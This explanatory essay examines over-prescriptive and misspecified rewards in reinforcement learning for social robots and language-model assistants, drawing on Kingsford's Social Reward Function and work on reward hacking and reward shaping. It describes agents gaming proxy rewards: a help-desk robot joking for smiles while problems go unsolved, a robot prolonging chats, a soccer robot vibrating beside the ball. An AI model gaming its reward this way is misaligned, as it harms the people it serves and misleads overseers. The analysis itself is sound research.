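# Over-prescriptive rewards for reinforcement learning agents that interact with people

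## Rewards, policies and what it means for an agent to do well with people

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest numerical score, or reward. Researchers use it to train game players, robot controllers and machines that interact with people, such as robots that greet visitors or tutor children. Someone has to decide what to reward, which is hard when people are involved. An over-prescriptive reward favours one way of behaving, such as smiling or keeping a fixed distance, and so rules out or penalises other ways that would serve people as well or better. Kingsford (2022) raised this worry about social robots in *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics*, and added that there is no guarantee of how good the prescribed solution is.

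A robot at a university help desk, for example, might help visitors with locked accounts and lost cards, and earn one point for every smile a camera detects on a visitor's face. This reward is reasonable, since people who leave a help desk satisfied often smile. The question is whether the robot that collects the most smiles also helps visitors most.

### States, rewards and policies

Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* describes the learning problem as a loop over discrete time steps. At each step the agent receives a representation of the state of its surroundings and takes an action. One step later it receives a reward, a single real number, and faces a new state. For the help-desk robot, the state might include what the visitor has said so far, her facial expression and whether her password still fails. Its actions might be to ask a question, reset the password, tell a joke or fetch a colleague.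 The *reward function* is the rule that assigns a number to each step, here 1 for a detected smile and 0 otherwise.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Comparing policies takes a score for a whole run of steps, and that score is the *return*:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99 and steps of one second, a smile ten seconds away is worth 0.90 of a smile now, and a smile a minute away is worth 0.55. The same joke may amuse one visitor and annoy the next, so we judge a policy by its average return over everything that might happen. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write this expected return as J(π), where π is the policy. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected return.

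Which policy is optimal under that definition depends on the reward. Suppose a robot has one minute with a visitor and can follow either of two policies. Under "fix", it works on the visitor's problem and solves it at the sixtieth second, when the visitor smiles once. Under "entertain", it tells jokes, gets a smile every ten seconds and solves nothing. With γ = 0.99 per second and one point per smile, "fix" earns 0.55 and "entertain" earns 4.28. With one point for a solved problem and nothing for smiles, "fix" earns 0.55 and "entertain" earns zero. Changing only the reward changes which policy is better, so calling a trained agent "optimal" is informative only if the reward is named.

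Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, make the same point about performance measures in general: each measure ranks policies in its own way, and even a flawless learning algorithm can do no better than the measure it optimizes. Real algorithms also have flaws, and an agent often settles on a policy well short of the optimum. A robot may therefore behave badly because its reward is poor or because its learning is unfinished. Knox and colleagues examined eight driving papers whose rewards included hints about how to drive. Only three reported the return their learned policies earned. In the other five, a reader cannot easily tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward or from the learning.

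### Sparse and dense rewards

A point for each solved problem is a *sparse* reward because it comes at most once per visit, at the end, and every other step earns zero. A *dense* reward gives the agent informative numbers throughout the visit. The difference matters because the agent has to work out which of its earlier actions contributed to the reward it received. If a sixty-step visit ends with the account still locked, a sparse reward doesn't indicate whether the trouble began with the greeting, a misheard name or the wrong menu.

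An agent that plays video games can make up for sparse rewards by running many trials, since a simulator runs much faster than the world. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, describe a shopping-mall robot by Papaioannou and colleagues that learned from simulated users before it met real ones. Kingsford therefore goes slightly too far in saying that this route is largely closed for social robots because engineers can simulate the robot but not the people. Still, Akalin and Loutfi count modelling human behaviour among the hard parts, and a policy that works on simulated shoppers must still be tested on real ones.

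Learning from real people is slow. In one study in Akalin and Loutfi's survey, Qureshi and colleagues used fourteen days of interaction data to teach a robot only when to wait, look at a person, wave or offer a handshake. People who give feedback deliberately, by pressing a button or touching a sensor, give less of it as they grow bored, and they praise more readily than they punish. Their reactions also lag behind the actions that caused them by varying amounts, so Tseng and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to human response times so that their robot could match each reaction to the right action.

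All this pushes designers towards signals they can collect continuously without anyone's effort, such as those from faces and voices. Kingsford's own proposal is a reward that software computes at each time step from the emotion in a person's face and voice. Knox and colleagues describe the same temptation in driving, where much of a trip's value shows only on arrival, so designers add rewards along the way for driving in the approved style.

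However, a frequent signal can still carry little information. Akalin and Loutfi observe that social cues may change slowly, which brings back the sparse-reward problem. If a camera produces one reading per second and fifty-eight out of sixty readings are "neutral", the robot learns very little from them.

### Two meanings of reward shaping

The usual name for adding such signals is *reward shaping*, and researchers use it in two senses.

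In the strict sense there is a *task reward*, which states what the agent is for, and the designer adds a separate *shaping reward* to help it learn. The agent trains on the sum. For the help desk, the task reward could be one point for a solved problem and the shaping reward w points for each smile. The two policies from before then earn

fix: 0.55 × (1 + w)  entertain: 4.28 × w

and "fix" stays ahead as long as w is below about 0.15. At w = 0.1 the smiles are a harmless hint. At w = 0.2 they have taken over, and the agent does better to tell jokes. Because the task reward exists separately, the designer can run this check. She can also look for additions that are safe at any weight, and Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, which form of addition has that property.

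In the loose sense, shaping covers any hand-design of the reward, whether or not there is also a task reward. Akalin and Loutfi use "interactive shaping" for methods that treat a person's feedback as the numerical reward, with or without a reward from the task. This looseness is also common outside social robotics. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 driving papers they surveyed used rewards that hint at good driving, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane. They examined eight of those 13 papers in detail, and none of the eight stated which part of its reward was the true objective and which was the hint.

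The distinction matters because many social agents have no task reward. Akalin and Loutfi describe a joke-telling robot by Weber and colleagues whose reward consisted of the audience's laughs and smiles, which is reasonable for a robot meant to amuse people. They also describe a tutoring robot by Gordon and colleagues whose reward was a weighted sum of the child's engagement and how positive the child's face looked, both measured by face-analysis software. The reward did not include what the child learned. In cases like these, the designed signals are the whole objective, so a theorem about preserving the best policy for the task does not apply because there is no separate task reward.

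The shopping-mall robot falls awkwardly between these cases. Its reward used preset numbers for completing the task and included the user's engagement. Visitors spent more time with the version that could chat than with one that only handled the task. The longer visits are a success if engagement was part of the goal, but they may just be delay if engagement was included to help the robot learn to give directions. The designer has to say which was intended, because the reward doesn't settle it.

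### Proxies, misspecification, hacking and noise

A *proxy reward* is a measurable reward that stands in for what the designer really wants. For example, a designer who wants an agent to help people might reward it when they smile. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes proxies that a designer writes by hand and proxies that an algorithm infers from human feedback. Most of the problems described below can affect either kind.

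*Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between the reward the agent receives and what its designers or users want. Often the reward omits something they care about. If the help-desk reward has no term for the people waiting in line, a policy that keeps nine people waiting scores the same as one that keeps nobody waiting, as long as the smiles are equal. Knox and colleagues therefore treat a missing attribute as a warning sign.

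A misspecified reward need not do damage, and Skalse and colleagues give an example of when it does and when it doesn't. A robot can clean any selection of three rooms, and each clean room is worth one point to its owner. If the proxy reward omits only the kitchen, giving one point each for the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a worse selection of rooms above a better one. At worst, it scores them the same. If the proxy omits the bedroom as well, it can rank a worse selection higher. Cleaning only the attic then scores one and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores zero, though the second plan is worth twice as much to the owner.

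*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward while the thing it stands for gets worse. At the help desk, the robot learns to keep visitors laughing and their accounts stay locked. The name suggests cunning, and Knox and colleagues object to it on that ground, since the agent has only optimised, correctly, the flawed function it was given to work with. There is more than one formal definition, and they disagree about cases. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards *hackable* if there are any two policies π and π′ with

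J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

so that moving from π to π′ looks like progress and is a loss. This concerns what could happen, whether or not a particular agent ever makes the move. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a test closer to practice. Choose a base policy, such as typical human driving. Hacking occurs when the policy trained on the proxy has a lower true reward than that base policy.

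In the help desk example, the human clerk is the base policy. By the base-policy test, a robot that jokes a great deal has hacked its reward if it solves fewer problems than the clerk. If it solves slightly more, it has not, even if a quieter robot would have solved twice as many. The loss in that case is called *regret*, which is the return, by the true reward, that the agent gives up by not following the best policy. An over-prescriptive reward can cause a lot of regret without any hacking in this sense, which makes the loss easy to overlook.

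*Goodhart's law* is the older and more general observation that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Skalse and colleagues trace it to Goodhart's work of 1975. Smiles may track good service well at desks where nobody's score depends on them, but stop tracking it once a robot trains on the smile count. This can take a while to happen. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments by Ibarz and colleagues in 2018 and Pan and colleagues in 2022, in which the proxy and the true reward rose together early in training, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. The help-desk robot might spend its first weeks learning to greet people and listen to them, which improves both smiles and service. A pilot study that ended at that point would make rewarding smiles look effective.

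Random noise in the reward is a different and milder problem. Suppose the camera randomly misses one smile in ten, whatever the robot is doing. Every policy's expected return falls by a tenth, so the ranking of policies stays the same and the optimal policy is still optimal. The robot only needs more visits to find it. Now suppose the camera mistakes nervous laughter for joy, a loophole that Kingsford raises. This increases the return of policies that make people nervous, which changes the ranking, and more data only makes the robot more confident in the wrong policy. Kingsford's software makes similar systematic errors. It tends to classify animated but neutral speech as fear or anger, so a robot trained on its output would have some incentive to steer people away from lively conversation. He warns that human labellers can also err systematically.

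The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to its harm. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting* measures misalignment by the average absolute gap between the proxy and the true reward over the situations the agent encounters. If a proxy gives one point too many at every step, the gap is large by this measure. Yet the error is harmless when all visits last equally long, because every policy gains the same amount and their ranking stays the same. It does matter if the robot can influence the length of a visit, since the robot then earns extra reward for prolonging it.

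### Four readings of social efficacy

These definitions all compare a proxy with a true reward, as if the true reward were known. When an agent interacts with people, it is often unclear what the true reward should measure. *Social efficacy* means how well an interaction serves the people in it, which can be interpreted in at least four ways.

One is the person's momentary reaction, such as a laugh after a joke or a frown at a question. This signal is dense and easy to collect, and both Kingsford's reward function and the joke-telling robot rely on it.

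Another is an observer's rating, which Kingsford used to test his function. He cut YouTube videos of people interacting into 437 ten-second clips, each with a human label for how much a robot should be rewarded for causing the scene. The function's output correlated with the labels at 0.491, so the two share about a quarter of their variance. Kingsford takes this as support for using the function as a reward. The support is limited, because the labels record what an onlooker thought, and the people in the clips might have answered differently. Akalin and Loutfi report such a difference in a study by Churamani and colleagues, where independent annotators rated the fit between a robot's facial expressions and the conversation more highly than did the participants who had talked with it.

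A checked outcome is a fact that someone can verify afterwards, such as whether an account was opened. Ritschel and colleagues built a robot that gives nutrition advice and computed its reward, without reading faces, from the calories and quantity of the drink the person then chose, which a smart scale could measure. Such an outcome is harder to dispute than a smile, but it covers only what the designer thought to check.

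The final consideration is whether the person benefits in the long run. Kingsford gives the example of someone exercising hard, whose face and voice show discomfort but who will be healthier for it. He would let the reward be negative during the exercise and rely on better moods later to outweigh it in the discounted sum, but he leaves open how well an agent could learn this in practice. Discounting makes this difficult. At γ = 0.99 per second, a benefit ten minutes later counts for about 0.25% of its value. For a benefit a week later to count for half its value, γ would have to be about 0.999999, and the robot would still need a way to find out how the person was doing by then.

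In a single visit to the help desk, each of the four measures can favour a different response from the robot. Suppose a student has been locked out of her account for the third time this month. If the robot teases her about it, she laughs out of embarrassment, and the camera records a success that an observer would not. If it listens patiently, apologises and books her an appointment with a technician for the next day, the observer is impressed but the account is still locked. It could reset the password in thirty seconds, as the system log would confirm, but she would be back the following week. Or it could spend ten minutes teaching her a recovery method she can use by herself. She would frown and the observer would find the robot pedantic, but she would not need to come back. Teasing gets the best result on smiles, listening on the observer's marks, the reset on the time taken to open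 the account, and teaching on how she gets on for the rest of the term.

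## When a reward prescribes too much: the argument and its premises

The designer of the help-desk robot's reward has to decide how much of a good visit to specify. Kingsford gives three options. Designers can use their own understanding to design the interaction in detail, for example by having the robot greet the visitor, smile and apologise for the wait. They can reward only the task and let the robot learn social skills as a by-product, which will happen if rude robots solve fewer problems. Or they can reward the few social signals that people are born able to perceive, such as a happy face, and let the robot learn the rest from experience.

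He prefers the last option because of how children learn. He reasons that a child has too little experience to work out social behaviour from nothing, so evolution must supply a starting bias, and he treats the child's inborn desires as a reward function. A robot with only a task reward would have to learn what evolution provides as well as what a child learns, which he thinks would take more interaction than anyone could collect. If the reward contains more than the inborn signals, the robot has more to learn from, but its designers have begun "assuming a solution", and the behaviour that maximises their reward may fail to serve people.

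To find out which signals are inborn, Kingsford looks at what infants can do and which social skills appear in every culture. Neither method is conclusive, because people mature so slowly that an ability first seen at age three could be inborn or learned, and a skill found in every culture could be one that everybody learns. He also accepts skills that everybody learns, if they are general enough. In practice, then, he separates general signals from local ones, which is easier to defend than separating inborn signals from learned ones.

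The argument has four steps:

1. Engineers cannot simulate people, so a social robot has to learn from a limited number of real interactions and needs a dense reward.
2. A dense reward has to name observable signs that an interaction is going well.
3. Any sign beyond those common to all humans assumes one particular way of behaving well.
4. The policy that the robot learns is optimal only relative to that assumption.

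The conclusion is that nothing guarantees the policy's social efficacy. The fourth step follows from the definition of "optimal". The rest of the argument is open to dispute, including how much the missing guarantee matters.

### Simulated people

When Kingsford wrote in early 2022, engineers had few ways to simulate a person talking to a robot. Language models have since made this easier. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to comfort people by having it talk to a larger one that played an upset user with a persona, a backstory and a hidden intention. The simulated user updated an emotion score between 0 and 100 after each reply, and the final score, divided by 100, was the reward for the conversation. This is close to rewarding a robot for happy faces, with text in place of faces. On a benchmark of emotional-support conversations, the small model's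 score rose from 13.3 to 79.2. However, the same language model played the user in both training and the benchmark by default, so the gain may partly reflect skill at getting high scores from that one simulator.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training with real people. They trained several copies of one assistant, changing only the simulated user. For one copy, a language model role-played the user from written instructions. For another, they first fine-tuned the same language model on messages people had sent to chatbots. Then 283 participants wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, which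 is indistinguishable from chance. The one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%.

The assistant that trained with the role-playing simulator learned mostly about that simulator. Automated judges gave its conversations 88.5 out of 100 with the role-playing simulator but only 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. The assistant that trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 82.5 with that simulator and 88.7 with the role-playing one, matching the assistant that had trained with the role-playing one.

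*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that language models playing customers mislead because they are too easy to deal with. The study used τ-bench, a customer-service test in which a language model normally plays the customer. In its 165 airline and retail tasks, 451 people played the customer instead, and the researchers compared 31 simulators with them. The simulators were more cooperative and more like one another than the people were, and they tended to give all their details at the start. When the agent made a mistake, people pushed back, while simulators changed their approach without objecting. The best simulator scored 76.0 on a 100-point index of resemblance to people, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. The participants were also acting out written roles, so customers who have really lost a booking may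 differ even more from the simulators.

Resembling people on that index is different from being useful for training. UserLM-8B, a model trained on the human side of chatbot conversations, scored only 62.0, well below several general-purpose models, yet Suh and colleagues trained their better simulator the same way. The two results don't contradict each other, because they come from different tasks and model sizes, but choosing a simulator by its index score alone could mislead a designer.

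The claim that nobody can simulate people is therefore now too strong for text conversation. Much less has changed for a robot in a lobby, which has to respond when people squint, step back or glance at the door, because these simulators don't reproduce those movements. To cope with an imperfect simulator, Akalin and Loutfi describe varying it at random and keeping a policy that works across many versions. Training with a single agreeable role-player gave poor results, which suggests that variety matters for simulated people too.

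Even if simulation stays poor, it doesn't follow that the reward must be dense. Wang and colleagues and Suh and colleagues both gave one reward per conversation, and their models still learned. The conversations were short, with at most ten turns in Wang's study and five exchanges in Suh's, so the reward was only mildly sparse. The models had also already learned a lot about how people talk from training on large amounts of text. Kingsford puts the robot's starting knowledge into the reward, as he believes evolution did for children. That knowledge can also go into the starting policy, which leaves less for the robot to learn from the reward.

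### What a dense reward has to name

A designer who wants feedback at every step still has some choice about what it measures. The feedback can track the task, for example by giving a small reward when the visitor's name matches an account. It can also come from the internal state of a simulator. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for managing a user's emotions, includes a simulated user with one number for how upset the user is and another for the state of the relationship. A reply earns a reward if it leaves the user less upset or more willing to engage. These rewards help the training algorithm separate helpful replies from harmful ones, but the benchmark evaluates the model only on the overall result of the conversation.

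That separation makes a dense reward less closely tied to an assumed solution, because the turn-by-turn signs can be rough guides when something else defines success. If they are weighted heavily enough, they can still lead the policy to behave badly, as the help-desk smiles did at a weight of 0.2. The separation is also harder to maintain with real people, because nobody can look up how upset a visitor is. The robot has to estimate it from what it can see or hear, and most designers use the face.

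### Do faces mean the same thing everywhere?

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether facial expressions are common to all humans. In the traditional view, each of six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) has its own typical facial expression. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, report that the debate continues and argue that people express emotion with the whole body and in ways that depend on the situation.

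Some of the evidence against universal expressions comes from the Hadza of northern Tanzania. They hunt and gather much of their food, which makes them a good test of the theory that expressions evolved as signals among hunter-gatherers. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies that found little evidence of universal emotion perception among them. The results better fit the idea that people read faces using knowledge learned from their culture.

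Professional actors' facial expressions are also only loosely linked to the emotions they portray. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Only three of the thirteen emotion categories (fear, happiness and surprise) had a moderately reliable and specific facial expression. Viewers' interpretations of a face also varied with the context. Since happiness is one of the three, smiles are among the better signs for a robot to look for.

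The largest study of the group, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024), supports the other side. The researchers collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching short videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, and had each person report what they felt. Similar feelings went with similar facial movements across these cultures. When the researchers averaged over everyone who watched a video, the faces predicted the feelings well, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. These results call for caution because the researchers told participants to use their faces expressively, only 61 participants were Japanese, and some of the researchers work at Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-reading software.

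The difference between the two sides is smaller for a robot than it looks. Cowen and colleagues found that predictions from one person's face were only modestly accurate, and a help-desk robot meets one person at a time. They also found that many facial movements differed in intensity between Japan and the other countries even when people reported similar experiences. A reward that grows with the strength of a smile would then give the robot different amounts for serving two visitors equally well.

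Even if it were settled that expressions are universal, the argument would still have a gap. Universality would mean that a sign has roughly the same meaning in Auckland and Osaka, but it wouldn't show that producing more of the sign makes people better off. Teasing a locked-out student may get a laugh in every culture without restoring her access. Conversely, a working password is a good thing to reward even though it isn't part of human nature.

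Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, also start from child development but recommend a different approach. They note that AI agents living among people will need skills specific to a region or social group, and argue that agents can acquire these only through practical interaction with the people concerned. Kingsford would agree that the robot has to learn local customs, but his scheme keeps the reward itself fixed. Sigaud and colleagues want people to be able to influence the agent's goals by teaching it, which leaves a way to correct the original designer.

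Some prescriptions are also plainly worth making. A designer's rule that a robot must not collide with people excludes an enormous number of behaviours, but hardly any of them would have served anyone. The robot should not have to learn this rule by hitting people. A rule against all physical contact is worse because it also excludes shaking hands or steadying someone who trips. Similarly, a rule that the robot keep a fixed distance from people would stop it from leaning in to hear a quiet visitor. How much a designer specifies therefore matters less than whether the specification excludes behaviour that people would have welcomed.

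### What a missing guarantee amounts to

If every step of the argument holds, the designer has no guarantee that the robot will serve people well, though it may still do so. The university has no guarantee about a human clerk either, and hires one on the evidence of past work. The missing guarantee becomes an objection only if someone shows that the loss is likely or large, either by observing the robot with people or by deriving a bound on its regret. Kingsford claims only that optimal behaviour under an over-engineered reward "might" not be effective enough.

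Rewarding only the final outcome does not guarantee a good interaction either. In τ-bench, the agent earns a reward only if the database ends up in exactly the expected state, regardless of how the user reacts. Zhou and colleagues found that this reward was largely unrelated to how people judged the quality of the interaction. It can also be over-prescriptive. If the agent finds a valid solution that the test's designers did not anticipate, it scores zero even if the customer is happy. Correctly refusing a request that breaks company policy also earns the same score as completing a request, so the reward does not distinguish between the two.

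Kingsford's own proposal, the Social Reward Function, has no guarantee either, and he concedes that it is still a proxy for what people value. So the lack of a guarantee is no reason to prefer any of his three options to the others. It is more useful to compare how much good behaviour each reward discourages, which a designer can investigate before building anything.

### A test for over-prescription

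The test is to name a behaviour that would serve the person at least as well as the one the reward favours, and then see whether the reward penalises it. In symbols, let π be the favoured policy and π′ the alternative. Let J_R be the expected return under the reward, and let E stand for how well the person fares. The reward is over-prescriptive for this pair if

E(π′) ≥ E(π) and J_R(π′) < J_R(π).

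The designer has to choose E beforehand, and it can't be the reward itself. For the help desk, E might be whether the visitor can still log in a month later. Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability requires the lower-scoring policy to be strictly better by the true reward, but a tie is enough for the argument here.

A tie matters because the same reward also applies to the robot's next visitor. If a cheerful manner and a quiet one suit the first visitor equally well, she loses nothing when a penalty on quietness makes the robot cheerful. But the next visitor may have just failed an exam and want a short answer and no jokes, and the same penalty then pushes the robot towards the wrong manner. The test therefore works best when the designer tries it on several quite different people.

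*Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world* (2018) describes an actual robot whose reward relies on three events, including a smile and a handshake, as indicators of a good interaction. If the robot's action leads to none of the three, the interaction counts as "banal/bad". Someone reading on a bench might prefer not to be disturbed. Leaving him alone would serve him at least as well as offering a handshake, and probably better, but it would still count as bad. The robot is rewarded for predicting these events, so it has a less direct incentive to approach him than if it earned a point per handshake, but the definition of a good interaction still doesn't include leaving someone in peace.

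The size of the penalty matters as well. *Show, Attend and Interact* (2017) compared five versions of a handshaking robot that differed only in the penalty for a failed handshake (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1). With no penalty, the robot kept trying to shake hands. With a high one, it became reluctant to offer its hand, which the researchers describe as rude. A penalty of 0.1 produced the most socially acceptable decisions on the test data. The researchers found this value by trying several and judging the resulting behaviour, and another building or country might need a different one.

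Almost any informative reward will fail the test somewhere. Discounting alone penalises a robot that takes a minute longer to reach the same result. A reward of zero for everything never fails, but the robot learns nothing from it. The test is most useful for finding specific behaviours that a reward discourages, so that the designer can ask how many people would have wanted them and how heavily the reward penalises them.

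### The Social Reward Function

Kingsford designed his reward function to avoid prescribing too much. He starts with four traits that he considers inborn and possible to build into a robot: recognising simple facial expressions, recognising emotion in a voice, liking touch and liking interaction. He leaves touch for later because people are more inclined to touch some robots than others, which would inflate those robots' scores.

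One software model reads the face and three read the voice. Each produces a list of numbers, one per emotion, scaled so that the list has length 1 as a vector. The function averages the lists for each channel and combines them at every time step:

r = k_face (w_face · x_face) + k_voice (w_voice · x_voice)

Here x_face and x_voice are the averaged readings. The weights in w_face and w_voice set how good or bad each emotion is, and the constants k_face and k_voice set how much each channel counts. Suppose the face weights are 0.71 for happiness, −0.71 for anger and zero for everything else, and k_face is 1. A face that the software reads as purely happy adds 0.71 to the reward, a purely angry one subtracts 0.71, and a purely neutral one adds nothing.

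The weights are design parameters, so they bring the designer's own opinions back into the reward. The infant research Kingsford cites concerns what infants can perceive, such as faces and emotional voices. The designer still has to decide how many points a robot should get for surprising someone, even if the expression of surprise is universal and can be told apart from fear.

The readings are also much more accurate for faces than for voices. Kingsford retrained each model and tested it on people who were not in its training data, which is the right test for a robot that will meet strangers. The face model picked the correct emotion 69% of the time. The voice models were right 33% to 34% of the time according to his summary, although his appendix gives only 16% for one of them. Their developers had published figures between 57% and 80%. One of the three voice models scored 97% on its training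 data and 33% on new speakers, so it had mostly learned the actors it trained on.

Unsurprisingly, then, the face alone reaches a correlation of 0.486 with human labels, close to the overall 0.491, while the voice alone reaches 0.142. The 437 clips also provide less evidence than 437 independent clips would, because they come from only 75 videos, and ten-second clips from the same senate hearing have a lot in common.

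Averages for each label show where the function goes wrong:

| Human label | Clips | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly negative | 29 | −0.258 |
| Slightly negative | 26 | −0.033 |
| Neutral | 158 | −0.087 |
| Slightly positive | 205 | 0.145 |
| Strongly positive | 19 | 0.215 |

Neutral scenes score lower than slightly negative ones, but the slightly negative group has only 26 clips, so the difference could easily be chance. The function still separates good scenes from very bad ones reasonably well. It scores ordinary, calm interaction slightly below zero, and such interaction makes up more than a third of the clips and most of what happens at a help desk.

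Kingsford writes that the function rewards the person's presence, but the formula has no term for it. The average face and voice scores were both negative, at −0.009 and −0.070, yet the average combined score was positive, at 0.027. Something else must have raised the total, most likely the presence reward.

He could not test the function on a robot because COVID restrictions kept his laboratory from running the experiments. He looked through ten existing datasets for a substitute and found none suitable. Most contained no robots, one had no sound, and in another the participants knew they were in an experiment. The correlation therefore describes how the function scores scenes that were already on YouTube, and doesn't show what a robot would do to raise its score.

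Whether the function is over-prescriptive depends on whose behaviour one looks at. It leaves the robot largely free to choose how to act, since joking, listening or fetching a colleague will all be rewarded if they lead to a happy face. This is an advantage over a script, and Akalin and Loutfi list the freedom to devise its own strategy among the benefits of letting a robot learn by reinforcement. However, the function is quite specific about how the visitor should look and sound. A reserved man who gets exactly the help he came for, thanks the robot with a nod and leaves will earn it less reward than a talkative man who beams throughout. If the robot can choose whom to approach, it will do better with the talkative man, and if it can't, it has an incentive to get the reserved man to act happy.

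The presence reward fails the test in a different way. A thirty-second password reset serves a hurried student at least as well as a ten-minute chat that ends in the same reset, but the robot collects the reward for twenty times as long during the chat. If the lobby is otherwise empty, the robot therefore gets more reward by keeping her talking. If there is a queue, the length of the chat makes no difference, because the next visitor steps up at once.

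### Exercise, comedy and nervous laughter

Kingsford discusses several situations in which a face is a poor guide. They fail for different reasons, so they need different remedies.

In the exercise example, the software may read a runner's discomfort correctly. Whether her better mood later can outweigh it depends on the discount factor. Take a half-hour session that scores −0.258 per second, the average for his strongly negative clips, and compare it with resting at a score of zero. Suppose that exercise then raises her score by a fixed amount for every second afterwards, indefinitely. For a coaching robot to prefer exercise, that amount has to exceed

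0.258 × (γ^−1800 − 1).

With γ = 0.9999 per second this is about 0.05, which seems achievable. With γ = 0.999 it is about 1.30, but the highest score any of his clips received was 0.907, so a robot that discounts at that rate will let her rest, however much good the exercise would do her. With γ = 0.9999, the robot's record of the day still contains only her grimaces, even if she feels wonderful at home all evening.

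*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* offers a partial repair.

In this 2025 work on dialogue systems, the software generates several possible replies at the same point in a conversation, and a simulated user reacts to each one. A positive reaction scores +1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −1, and each reply's reward depends on how its score compares with the others. If the runner would grimace whatever the coach said, the grimace no longer counts against the coach, and a remark that makes the hill a little easier earns credit. The comparison corrects for discomfort the runner would feel after any reply, but the conflict between feeling better now and being fitter later remains, because "you can stop now" would probably get the best reaction.

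The angry comedian is a simpler case, because his anger may be an act. People who know this can allow for it, but the function uses only his face and voice. Kingsford's own clips include a comedian speaking aggressively on his podcast. A human labelled the scene neutral, but the function scored it at around −0.29, slightly worse than the average strongly negative clip. A robot helping this man rehearse would lose points whenever it gave him a line he could deliver with real fury. It would score better by steering him towards gentler material, even if his audience wanted the furious routine. Giving more weight to later happiness doesn't help here, because there is no bad mood for it to offset, so the robot needs to know that he is performing.

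Nervous laughter causes the reverse problem, in which the reward function rewards bad behaviour instead of penalising good behaviour. Kingsford also gives the example of a robot that continually surprises people. For future work, he suggests collecting more data from real encounters with robots and training a second agent to search for behaviour that the function scores highly but human judges rate poorly.

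Closing such a loophole can make the reward more prescriptive. Suppose the designer notices that nervous people look away when they laugh, and changes the reward function to count laughter only when it comes with eye contact. The robot no longer earns reward by making visitors laugh nervously and look away. But it also earns none for amusing a shy visitor who looks at the floor when she laughs, so it has less reason to joke with her.

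## Which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

A designer who has a separate task reward can add the reward for smiles in a form that never changes which policy is best, instead of patching loopholes one at a time. The robot still gets frequent hints, but its optimal behaviour depends only on the task reward. Ng, Harada and Russell identified this form in 1999, and most hand-written bonuses don't have it.

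### The bicycle and the soccer player

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and drive it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected reward whenever the circle took it towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

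In a 2016 lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Toryn Klassen illustrated the problem with a row of positions that has a goal at one end. Every move has a reward of -1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so going back and forth gains 1 every two moves. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough earns more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

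*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a second case from the 1999 paper. A soccer-playing robot was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

A designer can reward contact with the ball without this result. *Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) describes a team of programs evolved for the 1998 RoboCup simulator competition. Goals alone gave the programs too little to learn from, because a first goal is, as a longer version of the paper puts it, a needle in a haystack. Andre and Teller therefore also scored players for approaching and kicking the ball, but scaled the scores so that each outweighed all the lesser ones combined. Kicking could change a player's score by at most a hundredth of a point over a whole game, so a player that vibrated beside the ball would have gained almost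 nothing. A goal was worth a full point, and a win was worth 30 points more than a loss.

The team finished in the middle of the rankings. It drew with a much stronger side by using an offside trap that had evolved in games against the previous year's champions. Nobody had written a reward for offside traps, and a reward for holding set positions might have prevented the trap from evolving.

This scheme works because a game has a fixed length and Andre and Teller capped what a player could earn from kicking during it. In a visit that can go on indefinitely, bonuses keep adding up, so making each one small is not enough.

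### The theorem and its proof

Let R be the task reward and F the shaping reward, so that the agent trains on R + F. When action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is F(s, a, s′). It is *potential-based* if there is a function Φ, called the potential, that gives each state a number such that

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back. For a problem with finitely many states and γ below 1, the theorem has two halves:

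- *Sufficiency:* if F is potential-based, every policy that is optimal for R + F is optimal for R, and every policy that is optimal for R is optimal for R + F.
- *Necessity:* if F is not potential-based, there are transition probabilities and a task reward R for which no policy that is optimal for R + F is optimal for R.

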